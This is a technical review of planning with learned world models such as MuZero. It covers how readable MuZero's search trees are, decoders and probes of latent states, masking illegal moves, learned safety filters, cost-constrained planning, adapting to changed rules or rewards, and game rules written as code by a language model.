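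Other researchers have used uncertainty to make planning more cautious. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) describes a robot planner whose tree search accounts for the model's uncertainty when selecting and adding branches. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) proposes cutting off imagined sequences once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Tian and colleagues penalised plans on which five versions of a model disagreed. This raised success in the door task from 39% to 61%, less than their own repair achieved.

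All such methods depend on detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. This is difficult in MuZero because the search uses only latent states below the root. If the dynamics function turns an unfamiliar situation into a latent state that resembles a common one, a novelty measure based on that state will be low. Tian and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their models, where bad plans ended in predicted states that looked ordinary. When every available action is unfamiliar, as in an emergency that never occurred in training, even a good estimate of uncertainty does not reveal what each action would do.

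## Can people still read what the planner is considering?

People can read which actions MuZero's search tried, how often it tried each one and what values it gave them. They cannot directly read what the model predicted would happen, because every node in the tree holds a latent state rather than a real position, as in AlphaZero's tree. Researchers have trained decoders to turn MuZero's latent states back into boards and screen images. These reconstructions are often accurate when the play is close to familiar play, but they do not prove that the search uses the information they show.

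### Reading the two trees

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used AlphaZero's search trees to teach four chess grandmasters. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero preferred g5, even though Black can attack the bishop there by advancing a pawn to h6, after which it retreats to e3 anyway. The reason appears in one line of the search tree, where White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and comes out ahead only because the pawn's advance to h6 has weakened the black king's defences. If the bishop goes straight to e3, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move "clever as it provokes h6".

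Before seeing any of AlphaZero's lines, the four players chose its move in 0%, 33%, 25% and 38% of their puzzles. Afterwards, on new puzzles about the same ideas, they chose it in 42%, 58%, 42% and 44%. Each player saw at most 48 puzzles of varying difficulty, so these gains are only a rough measure of what they learned.

MuZero's tree for the same position would also consist of chess moves, and a person could play them out on a board. That would show where the moves really lead, but not what the dynamics function computed. If a path contains an illegal move, there is no position to set up. Outside games, people often have no simulator for playing out the actions. A robot's tree might contain the sequence "push, push, lift" with a value at each step, and a person could not tell whether the model predicts that a cup will slide or tip over.

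### Turning latent states into pictures

Hung Guei and colleagues, in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder on five games: Go on a 9 × 9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15 × 15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The decoder d turns a latent state s into a predicted observation, ô = d(s). They added two terms to MuZero's loss:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d · L_d + λ_c · L_c.

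L_d measures how far the decoded pictures are from the real observations, both for the current latent state and for the five unrolled ones. L_c, a term like EfficientZero's, keeps the unrolled latent states close to the encoded observations. The weights λ_d and λ_c were 1 and 0 in the board games, and 25 and 1 in the Atari games.

The decoder had little effect on playing strength. The table gives average scores for the Atari games and Elo ratings for the board games, where the version without a decoder is fixed at 1,000.

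| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9) | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of the points in a match. When Guei and colleagues tried eight combinations of the two weights in Go, the ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, so the decoder probably did not cause the gain. Hamrick and colleagues had also trained MuZero to predict observations, which made its model slightly more accurate without changing its behaviour much.

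In positions from the end of training, the decoded Go and Gomoku boards showed the stones accurately. The Atari pictures had roughly the right outlines, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurry in Ms. Pac-Man. Both boards and pictures were worse for situations from the start of training, which the finished program no longer met in its own play. Those boards had blurry stones in the wrong places, and some Breakout bricks disappeared.

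The decoded images got worse as the model was unrolled further. Board positions stayed clear for a few steps and were blurry after 20. Even so, in plots of whole games, the decoded boards followed the course of the real game from beginning to end. In Atari, the decoded screens followed the real ones over five unrolled steps, the number used in training, but not over much longer sequences.

The quality of the pictures depended heavily on how the program was trained. In Breakout, they were mostly wrong when λ_d was 15 or less, and much clearer when λ_c was 1 than when it was 0. Designers who want a readable MuZero may therefore have to train it for that purpose. The pictures then come from a modified program, and a MuZero trained without a decoder may arrange its latent states differently.

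### Impossible positions in a Gomoku tree

Guei and colleagues also decoded part of a Gomoku search tree and drew the true board beside each decoded one. The two matched wherever the moves were legal. Other nodes held situations that cannot occur in the game, such as a player putting a stone on an occupied square, or White completing five in a row after Black had already won. The decoded boards there were blurry, which the researchers take as a sign that the model was unfamiliar with such positions.

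Blur could therefore be a sign that a node is impossible, though ordinary positions also become blurry after long unrolling. A test for legality alone might be clearer. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that language models trained to write plans encode whether an action is valid, and that a simple linear formula can extract this information.

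After White's late five in a row, MuZero still predicted a win for Black, and its prediction remained confident as the search added moves. To test this more widely, the researchers unrolled 500 games from the first position to the end, then continued each for another 100 steps. The predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end. MuZero's designers had intended this when they treated the end of a game as an absorbing state. Nodes beyond the end of the game became more common in larger trees and in positions close to the end.

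A person reading such a tree could easily misjudge it, because the search uses each position's value. An impossible position looks like a serious fault but does no harm if its value is right, and the value may be wrong even when the board is perfectly clear.

### Errors that cancel out

The search can also tolerate some wrong values because it averages over many nodes. Suppose an action's true value is 0.6 and the network's estimates at three nodes beyond it are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The errors are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, so the average is exactly right. Guei and colleagues write each estimate as the true value μ plus an error δ, so that after n estimates the average is

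μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n.

The search still settles on the best action if the average error shrinks to zero as the search grows. But if all three errors in the example were +0.2, the average estimate would stay at 0.8 no matter how many nodes the search added.

The researchers compared average values along unrolled sequences with those the network gave to the real observations. In Go and Gomoku, the gap was smaller when averaged over 15 or 30 steps than at a single step. In Pong, averaging barely reduced the gap because the unrolled values were consistently too high or too low, but the error stayed within limits. A bias that is the same for every action does not affect which action the search prefers. These measurements used moves from real games, so they don't show that errors also cancel for the unusual moves a search may try. They also measure agreement with the network's own values,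 which may be wrong.

The results on playing strength fit this explanation. Larger searches continued to help in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, which the program had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of passes per move.

### Imagined and observed states drift apart

A decoder may also struggle because MuZero can represent the same situation in two ways. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained small versions of MuZero on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The latent state had only four numbers, so they could view it by projecting it into three dimensions. MuZero had largely recovered the task's true two-dimensional state space, the car's position and speed, without being trained to do so, but had bent and stretched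 that space so that situations with similar values lay close together.

They then traced one successful run through the latent space in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation with the representation function h. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and used the dynamics function g to predict the later states from the same actions. The two paths should describe the same events, but MuZero's loss does not require them to match. The paths separated, with g's path running through a different region of the latent space, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other runs.

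The predictions can still be right despite this drift. De Vries and colleagues let the program see a real observation only once every few steps, so it had to rely on g in between. All versions still solved Mountain Car with one observation every ten steps. The prediction function had apparently learned to get useful policies and values from g's latent states, wherever they lay. But a decoder trained only on the output of h could decode them incorrectly. Guei's team avoided this problem by training their decoder on latent states from both h and g.

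De Vries and colleagues also tried to bring the paths together by pulling g's output towards h's or by adding a decoder. Both changes kept the paths closer and sped up learning in Mountain Car, but neither helped in Cart Pole. One version that pulled the states together solved Mountain Car with 200 steps between observations, though the researchers ran this test only once. All these networks were tiny compared with those that play Go or Atari.

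### What a decoder can prove

A decoder can recover a fact from the latent state, but the search uses only the rewards, values and policies that MuZero's own functions compute, not the decoder's picture.

Suppose a latent state has three numbers, x, y and w. MuZero's predicted value is x + w, and none of its other predictions depend on y. A decoder draws a room using x and y, where y records whether the door is open. Changing y therefore opens the door in the picture without affecting the plan, and the picture doesn't show w, which does affect the plan. Someone who saw a closed door in every decoded picture would know that the model had recorded the door, but not whether the door affected the search.

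An object's absence from the decoded image is also weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. MuZero played Breakout well although the decoder didn't draw the ball. The ball covers very few pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's loss. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) looked for the ball directly in two other learned models of Breakout, IRIS and DIAMOND, using probes, which are small functions trained to predict one fact from a network's internal numbers. Linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

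A powerful decoder can make the opposite error and add details from its own training. Because it was trained on many ordinary boards, it may decode an unclear latent state as a plausible position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) similarly kept their probes simple so that the probes wouldn't learn complex relationships of their own.

Being able to decode the current state perfectly from a model's latent state does not show that the model predicts the future correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, demonstrated this by adding random errors to the transitions of an exact simulator. A probe could still recover the full state from each encoded observation, with an R² of 1, while planning got steadily worse. They then tested TD-MPC2, which, like MuZero, plans with learned values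 and a learned policy. When it learned from camera images on two simple control tasks, it scored well even though its predicted latent states bore almost no relation to the real ones. Its score dropped sharply when they removed the reward, value and policy networks and planned with the dynamics alone. Those networks had been compensating for the bad predictions, so images decoded from the predicted states would not have explained the program's choices.

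In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a planner that chooses the actions whose predicted latent state is closest to the goal's. They trained four versions for Push-T. Probes recovered facts about the task almost equally well from all four, with R² differing by at most 0.03, but success rates ranged from 49% to 93%. The versions held much the same information but arranged it differently, and the planner's distance measure depends on that arrangement.

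### AlphaZero's evaluations were opaque too

A reader can see the positions in AlphaZero's tree but not why the network gave one of them a value of 0.6. McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts inside the network by training linear probes at each layer. They used positions from 100,000 human games, none of which AlphaZero had trained on. Some concepts were simple, such as having both bishops, and others came from Stockfish's hand-written evaluation function.

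Many concepts became easier to predict as training went on. By the tenth of the 20 main layers in AlphaZero's network, a probe could predict Stockfish's overall score with an R² above 0.75. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe's score was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search will follow the exchange, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account at once.

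These probes have the same weakness as MuZero's decoders. McGrath and colleagues warn that they show only correlation, and that the network may hold something that merely goes along with the human concept. Schut and colleagues went further by searching for concepts that explain AlphaZero's choices. They compared the line that the search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal numbers z such that

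v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step along the lines. To test whether the network used such directions, they found them for known chess themes and pushed its internal numbers that way. AlphaZero's policy then solved more puzzles on the same theme, which is better evidence of use than a successful probe.

Some look-ahead also happens inside the network, where the tree doesn't show it. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without its search. According to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), the version studied processes each of the 64 squares separately. Researchers can therefore replace the internal numbers for one square and see how the chosen move changes. In some tactical positions, the squares where pieces would land on later moves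 had an unusually large effect on that choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other learned preferences can override this look-ahead.

AlphaZero's tree is therefore an incomplete record of what the program considered, but it shows exactly what position each move would lead to. People only have to interpret the network's judgement of that position. With MuZero, they also have to interpret the model's prediction of what each move would lead to.

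### Changing a plan to test it

The most convincing way to show that a program uses a plan is to change the plan and see whether the program's behaviour changes to match. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a Sokoban program that has no separate world model and no search tree. The program's internal numbers form a grid that matches the board. A probe used these numbers to predict, for each square, whether the program would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to their targets. When the researchers made the program wait five steps before moving, the routes became more accurate.

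They then built levels with a short route and a long one. Using the directions the probes had found, they changed the network's internal numbers to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When made at the last of the network's three layers, these changes caused the program to walk the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. Changes meant to make it push a box along the long route worked in 80.6% of trials, compared with 4.1% for random changes.

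In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this kind. Some of its weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned world model. The network extends routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a route meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

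The random changes in Bush's experiment are an important control, because any large enough disturbance will alter what a network does. Zhang shifted the internal numbers of IRIS along the directions associated with the ball's and paddle's positions, and larger shifts changed its predictions more. He reports no comparison with random directions, so this is weaker evidence that IRIS uses those positions. But a shift along the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of an equal shift along the ball direction, which suggests the direction matters.

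Designers could apply the same test to MuZero's tree. If a probe finds a direction that represents an open door, they could shift a latent state along it and run the search again. If the values and policies stay the same, the search probably doesn't use that information, even if a decoder shows the door clearly. A change would be harder to interpret because, as McGrath and colleagues point out, altering a network's internal numbers can push them far outside the range that occurred in training.

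## Can designers still forbid an action or change a rule?

Designers can still stop MuZero from making a particular move in a real game by removing it from the rules engine's list of legal moves, because MuZero masks illegal moves at the root of every search. It doesn't mask moves below the root, so the search can still consider plans that include the forbidden move. Forbidding a result, such as a spill, is harder because the planner has to predict the result before it can avoid it. Changing a rule or a goal usually requires new training.

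### Illegal moves inside the search

A low prior may not keep a long search away from an illegal move. Suppose a node below the root has two legal moves, each with a prior of about 0.5 and an average value of 0.05, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. It also has an illegal move with a prior of 0.001, which the search has not tried, so its value starts at 0. After 100 visits, split evenly between the legal moves, the selection formula that Schrittwieser and colleagues give produces these scores:

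illegal: 0 + 0.001 · (10 / 1) · 1.26 ≈ 0.013

legal: 0.05 + 0.5 · (10 / 51) · 1.26 ≈ 0.17

The search ignores the illegal move. After 10,000 visits, the last factor has grown to 1.66 and the scores are

illegal: 0 + 0.001 · (100 / 1) · 1.66 ≈ 0.17

legal: 0.05 + 0.5 · (100 / 5,001) · 1.66 ≈ 0.07

so the search would by then have tried the illegal move. The scores cross at about 3,000 visits, which MuZero's usual 800 passes never reach, but a search a hundred times as long could. If the legal moves were worth 0.5 instead of 0.05, the crossing would come at about 44,000 visits. The search is therefore most likely to try an impossible move when every legal one looks bad.

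When the search tries an illegal move below the root, the dynamics function returns a latent state for an event that never happened in training, and the prediction function assigns that state a value. If the value is low, the search wastes one pass, but if it is high, the search spends more passes on the illegal move and the average value of the moves leading to it rises. MuZero may therefore choose a legal move now because of an illegal follow-up that the root mask will block on the next turn. The decoded Gomoku tree contained illegal moves of this kind, though the program still played well.

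A new ban is more troublesome because the network has not learned to give the move a low prior. If designers forbid castling after training, its prior may still be 0.3 in many positions, and the search will try castling within a few passes. Masking it throughout the tree is difficult because MuZero's move encoding records the squares a piece leaves and reaches, but not the type of piece. Castling from e1 to g1 therefore has the same code as a rook sliding between those squares. To tell them apart, a program would have to replay the moves in the search tree on an actual board, which requires the rules engine that the learned model replaced. Further training with the root mask would gradually lower the prior.

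### Why an outcome is harder to ban

A mask can forbid an action by checking it against a list, but to forbid an outcome, the planner needs a model that represents the forbidden condition in the state the action leads to. MuZero's loss does not guarantee this. For example, the model may not represent a door that never affects the reward.

The observations may also lack the information a rule depends on. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a rule that the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on camera and infrared images. Each model had a safety filter, a program that overrides the robot's action when it predicts a violation. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time,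 while the camera-only filter failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

The researchers estimate that the camera image removed only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while the infrared image removed 80%. Accuracy alone would have understated this difference, since a simple probe could tell safe wax from overheated wax with 87% accuracy from the camera image and 97% from the infrared image. Most of the wax in the data was safe, so a probe could score well while missing many of the dangerous cases.

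The wax experiment used Dreamer models, which are trained to reconstruct their camera images. MuZero is not, so its learned state could leave out temperature even with an infrared camera.

Kim and colleagues then trained a third model that received only camera images but was trained to reconstruct the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera. The model had apparently learned from the extra training target that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the camera images still could not show when the wax was close to the limit.

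In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera can detect a spill once it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. The camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. A model with a touch sensor made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

The researchers compensated by making the filters more cautious. They set each filter's threshold to let through about 12% of the dangerous pours, and in the test both filters let through 14%. The camera-only filter did this by blocking most pours, including harmless ones. It allowed only 18% of pours from an empty bottle, while the filter with touch allowed 60%. A designer can therefore enforce a ban on something the model predicts badly, but the robot will also refuse many harmless actions.

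### How a safety filter works

Engineers have long used safety filters with hand-written models. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) explains that classical filters offer principled guarantees but typically need known states, known dynamics and a hand-designed set of failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaced all three with learned parts so that a robot could avoid failures that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

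They labelled images as safe or unsafe and trained a classifier ℓ(z) that is negative when the latent state z represents a failure. They then trained a safety value on sequences imagined by the world model:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted state after action a. Suppose nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ(z) is 0.8, but the two available actions lead to states with safety values of −0.3 and −0.1. Then V(z) is −0.1, which means that a spill is coming whatever the robot does. The filter has to act before the robot gets that far. It lets the ordinary policy act while the next state's safety value stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a second policy trained to keep that value high.

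The filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with a policy learned by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even a perfectly trained filter would avoid failures only in the robot's own representation of the world. Such a filter could check MuZero's chosen action before it took effect. As with the root mask, the search could still include actions that the filter would later block.

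World models can also predict safe results for dangerous actions in unfamiliar situations. UNISafe, the filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), therefore treats unfamiliar latent states as unsafe. It detects them by measuring how much the predictions of several networks differ. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found a case where this fails. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks made similar wrong predictions, so the measured difference stayed low until the car hit an obstacle.

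Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes from the next observation. The recent errors set a radius q around the next prediction ẑ, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within it:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q.

If the predicted state has a safety value of 0.4 but another state within the radius has −0.1, the filter intervenes. When predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

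Experiments compared four filters in 480 runs with a real robot arm, which replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best rival. In a simulated task with a changed world model, UNISafe had fewer failures but often stalled without finishing. The new filter reacts to errors only after they appear. Its theorem limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not limit how often the robot fails.

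This method would suit EfficientZero better than the original MuZero, whose encoded and predicted latent states can diverge even when its predictions are good.

Most of these filters enforce a ban chosen before training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes one that accepts a new ban while the robot is running, given as an image of the forbidden outcome. During training, any image from the world model's data could serve as the forbidden one. This comes closer to editing a rule, but designers can't use an image to limit something the camera doesn't show, such as the temperature of the wax.

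### Planning within a cost limit

Designers can also put the restriction inside the planner, so that it looks for good plans among the permitted ones. The usual method records a cost c for each violation, separately from the reward r, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d.

*Threshold UCT* (2024) develops such a method for tree search and describes it as a more explicit way to control safety than adjusting the rewards by hand. It criticises an earlier method that ignored cost while building the tree and applied the limit only when choosing the final action. That search may spend most of its passes on plans that the limit rules out, which is also the weakness of a mask at the root.

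Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, added costs to TD-MPC2, whose model is value equivalent like MuZero's. Their program, SPOWL, trains the model to predict the cost of each step and the total future cost, as well as rewards and values. Its planner simulates many action sequences and favors those with at least as much predicted reward as the current policy's average and no more predicted cost. If the resulting plan is predicted to be worse than the policy's own action on either count, SPOWL follows the policy.

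The table compares it with the original TD-MPC2, which ignores costs, in simulated robot tasks. Each figure is the total for one episode after 5 million training steps.

| Task | Reward, SPOWL | Reward, TD-MPC2 | Cost, SPOWL | Cost, TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal 1 | 26.9 | 27.5 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, Goal 2 | 13.7 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 179.0 |
| Point robot, Button 1 | 10.0 | 33.4 | 5.4 | 103.3 |
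| Ant robot, Goal 1 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 70.9 |

A value-equivalent model can support a restriction if designers train it to predict the relevant cost. Adding a decoder for the robot's observations reduced rewards without improving safety. But the designers had to define the costs before training, and SPOWL still committed violations while it was learning. It also needed to predict long-term cost, because in a version that counted only the next three steps, a limit of one violation per plan could allow about 70 in a 200-step episode.

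A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. If one episode in 100 has a cost of 50 and the rest have none, the average is 0.5, which satisfies a limit of 1. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a guarantee about expected cost does not rule out violations. It also distinguishes errors in the model from omissions in the objective, because a planner with perfect predictions can still cause a harm that nobody included in the costs.

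In results from November 2026, performance still varied widely. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the planner violated its constraints less often than standard sampling methods given the same computing time, but between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. Most of these violations came after the model had marked the plan as unsafe, but the planner had no fallback to prevent them. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) reports no violations in 288 trials using a method that converts latent predictions into the relative motion of objects and applies physical limits to it. If the trials were independent, that result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%.

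MuZero's original search has no cost limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding either a cost prediction and a search that keeps the predicted cost within a limit, or an outside safety layer.

### Changing the rules of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) used AlphaZero to try nine changes to the rules of chess. One removed castling, another made stalemate a win, and others let pawns move sideways or let players capture their own pieces. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant, using the same settings and a million training steps.

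One of their examples shows why a network trained on the old rules would be inadequate. In a variant where pawns advance only one square at a time, Black moves a knight to a5. This looks like a mistake in ordinary chess, because White can push a pawn two squares to b4 and attack two knights at once. Under the new rule, the pawn can't reach b4 in one move, so Black's move is sound. A network trained on ordinary chess would probably undervalue the move, even though the edited engine would immediately exclude the pawn's double step from the search.

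Games played by the new programs also showed that a small rule change can affect the whole game. At one second per move, White scored 51.8% in ordinary chess and 56.8% in Torpedo, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board. Some changes required a second change to keep games from going on forever. When pawns could move backwards, for instance, the designers stopped letting pawn moves reset the count for the fifty-move rule.

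Editing the game engine would change the games MuZero plays, but not the ones its learned model simulates during search. If stalemate became a win, AlphaZero's search would give the new result to every stalemate it reached, even before retraining. MuZero's search would keep valuing stalemate as a draw until training on enough new games had changed its network. MuZero therefore has to learn the new rule as well as how to play under it. Tomašev and colleagues did not test old networks under the new rules, so they did not measure how much the exact engine would help before retraining.

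### Changing one reward

*The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tested whether MuZero could use one new fact to revise its plans everywhere, as a good planner should. The task, named for Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), has two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2, so the program should head for T1 from most places.

Once the program has learned this, the researchers lower the reward at T1 to 1. They then train it only in a small area around T1, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. It sees the new reward many times but gets no new experience of the rest of the environment. Finally, they start it between the two goals, where the best choice is now T2, and let it train everywhere.

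The LoCA regret measures how much of this last stage the program needs before it heads for the right goal:

regret = Σᵢ (1 − fᵢ) · Δ,

where fᵢ is the fraction of test runs that reach T2 in time at the i-th test, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. With tests every 500 steps and results of 0, 0.5 and then 1 from there on, the regret is 500 + 250 = 750. An ideal planner scores 0 because it changes course before any further training.

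The researchers ran this test on a version of Mountain Car, with T1 at the top of the hill and T2 at the bottom, and compared MuZero with Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero adds random noise to the priors at the root of its search to explore, and the amount of noise made a large difference.

| Program | LoCA regret, in thousands of steps |
|---|---|
| Sarsa | 7.30 |
| MuZero, 10% noise | 5.93 |
| MuZero, 20% noise | 2.24 |
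| MuZero, 40% noise | 4.35 |
| Ideal planner | 0 |

For these results, the researchers trained MuZero by unrolling its model for three steps. Unrolling it for five gave similar figures, and doubling the search from 50 passes to 100 made little difference. With 60% noise or more, MuZero no longer learned the right policy. Even with the best setting, which the researchers picked by its score on this test, MuZero performed well below an ideal planner in a very simple task.

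*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) suggests that MuZero's network keeps learning that the rest of the environment leads to a valuable T1 because of how the program stores its value targets. Each target includes the value a search assigned when the program originally played that part of the game. While the program practises near T1, it still trains on old records from elsewhere, and their stored values reflect the old reward of 4.

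They showed a similar failure in a small grid world, using two planners that learned the same kind of model. One updated the values of randomly chosen states and adapted to the new reward. The other updated only its current state's value and did not adapt, because it never left the area around T1. This supports their explanation, though they did not test it directly by changing MuZero's targets. MuZero Reanalyze would refresh some old targets with new searches, but a search that stops short of the goal would still rely on the old values.

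An exact rules engine alone would not solve this problem. The goals in Mountain Car are 80 to 120 steps away, too far for a search of 50 passes to reach, so a program like AlphaZero would also depend on values it learned under the old reward.

Wan and colleagues also question how informative the size of the regret is. A better representation or more exploration can speed up the last stage of training without any planning, so they draw conclusions only from whether the regret is zero. By that standard, MuZero's failure to adapt matters more than its lead over Sarsa.

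### Searching for predicted rewards

AlphaZero's search always scored a checkmate as a win, whereas MuZero's search uses whatever rewards and values its network predicts. Designers still set the real reward, but it affects the search only through what the network has learned about it.

The search also tends to select plans that the network overrates. Suppose ten plans are all worth 0.5, and the network rates each one 0.1 too high or too low at random. The chance that it overrates at least one is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%, so the plan with the highest predicted value is almost certainly overrated. AlphaZero has the same problem with its value estimates, but not with the results of finished games.

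Real experience corrects some of these errors, but only while MuZero is still training. If it overrates a plan and follows it, the environment returns the true reward and training can lower the prediction. But MuZero may never try a plan it underrates, in which case it collects no evidence of the mistake.

Even continued training may not be enough for a program to adapt after its goal changes. Wan and colleagues ran a version of the LoCA test on DreamerV2 and on PlaNet, which searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward. Both had to move a simulated arm to one of two targets. When the programs kept their old training data, their reward predictions for the first target stayed too high. DreamerV2 still chose that target even after much longer training in the whole environment.

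When the researchers deleted the old data, DreamerV2 did learn the new reward at the first target, but its network forgot the rewards everywhere else because it no longer had examples from those places. A simpler planner with a linear model adapted to a changed reward in Mountain Car, since learning about one situation affected its predictions for only a few others. When the researchers replaced the linear model with a neural network, this planner also forgot.

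## Can a language model write the rules back as code?

A language model can often write a working rules engine for a board game from rules in ordinary prose and a few recorded games. A tree search can then run on this program, called a code world model, instead of on a learned dynamics function. People can read and edit the code. The method works best when the prose rules are complete, because a program can pass the automatic tests even if it lacks a rule that the prose left out.

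### From prose to a program

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write such programs. First, players that choose moves at random complete five games, and the system records every state, move, reward and list of legal moves. The language model receives these records and the rules in prose, then writes Python functions in the format of the OpenSpiel games library. Like AlphaZero's rules engine, these functions list the legal moves, return the next state after a move, and give the rewards, whose turn it is and whether the game has ended.

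Each recorded step becomes an automatic test. If X plays in the centre of an empty tic-tac-toe board, for example, the program must return a board with an X in the centre, make it O's turn and list the eight remaining squares as legal. The share of tests a program passes is its transition accuracy. When a test fails, the language model receives the code and the error message and writes a new version. The system keeps earlier versions so it can go back to one if a correction makes the program worse. It stops when a version passes every test or after 500 calls to the language model.

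An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search then uses the finished program, making 1,000 passes before each move. No neural network guides this search. It usually estimates a new node's value from ten random playouts, but in two games it uses a value function that the language model also wrote as code.

Games with hidden cards need one more function, which guesses what the player cannot see. If the deck contains only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king, the function should sometimes give the opponent the jack and sometimes the queen. Each search pass starts from one such guess. A test replays the guessed history and checks that it produces what the player saw.

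### Results in ten games

Lehrach and colleagues tested the method on ten games. They invented four of them, so Gemini could not have memorised the rules of those four. The table covers the five games in which both players can see everything, with results averaged over playing first and second. Accuracy was measured on matches the language model had not seen. One opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and the other ran the same kind of search on the true rules.

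| Game | Test accuracy | Wins against Gemini | Share of those wins by forfeit | Wins against true rules | Losses against true rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 100% | 1.5% | 48.5% | 51.5% |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 100% | 91% | 0% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Generalized chess (new) | 100% | 100% | 94.5% | 33.5% | 30% |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 100% | 100% | 7.5% | 92.5% |

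The code world models matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. Many of their wins were forfeits, which happened when Gemini chose an illegal move. The players had no list of legal moves. The backgammon and generalized chess results therefore mainly reflect Gemini's failure to follow the rules. Connect Four is better evidence for planning, because Gemini almost always made legal moves there and still lost every game.

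Against an opponent that searched with the true rules, the programs were about level in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and generalized chess. They did better in generalized tic-tac-toe, where their search also used the written value function and the opponent's did not. They lost heavily in backgammon, according to Lehrach and colleagues' own figures, although the paper describes the two sides as similarly good in every game. The backgammon program got about one test transition in 1,500 wrong. Such rare errors may have caused the losses, but the study does not establish that.

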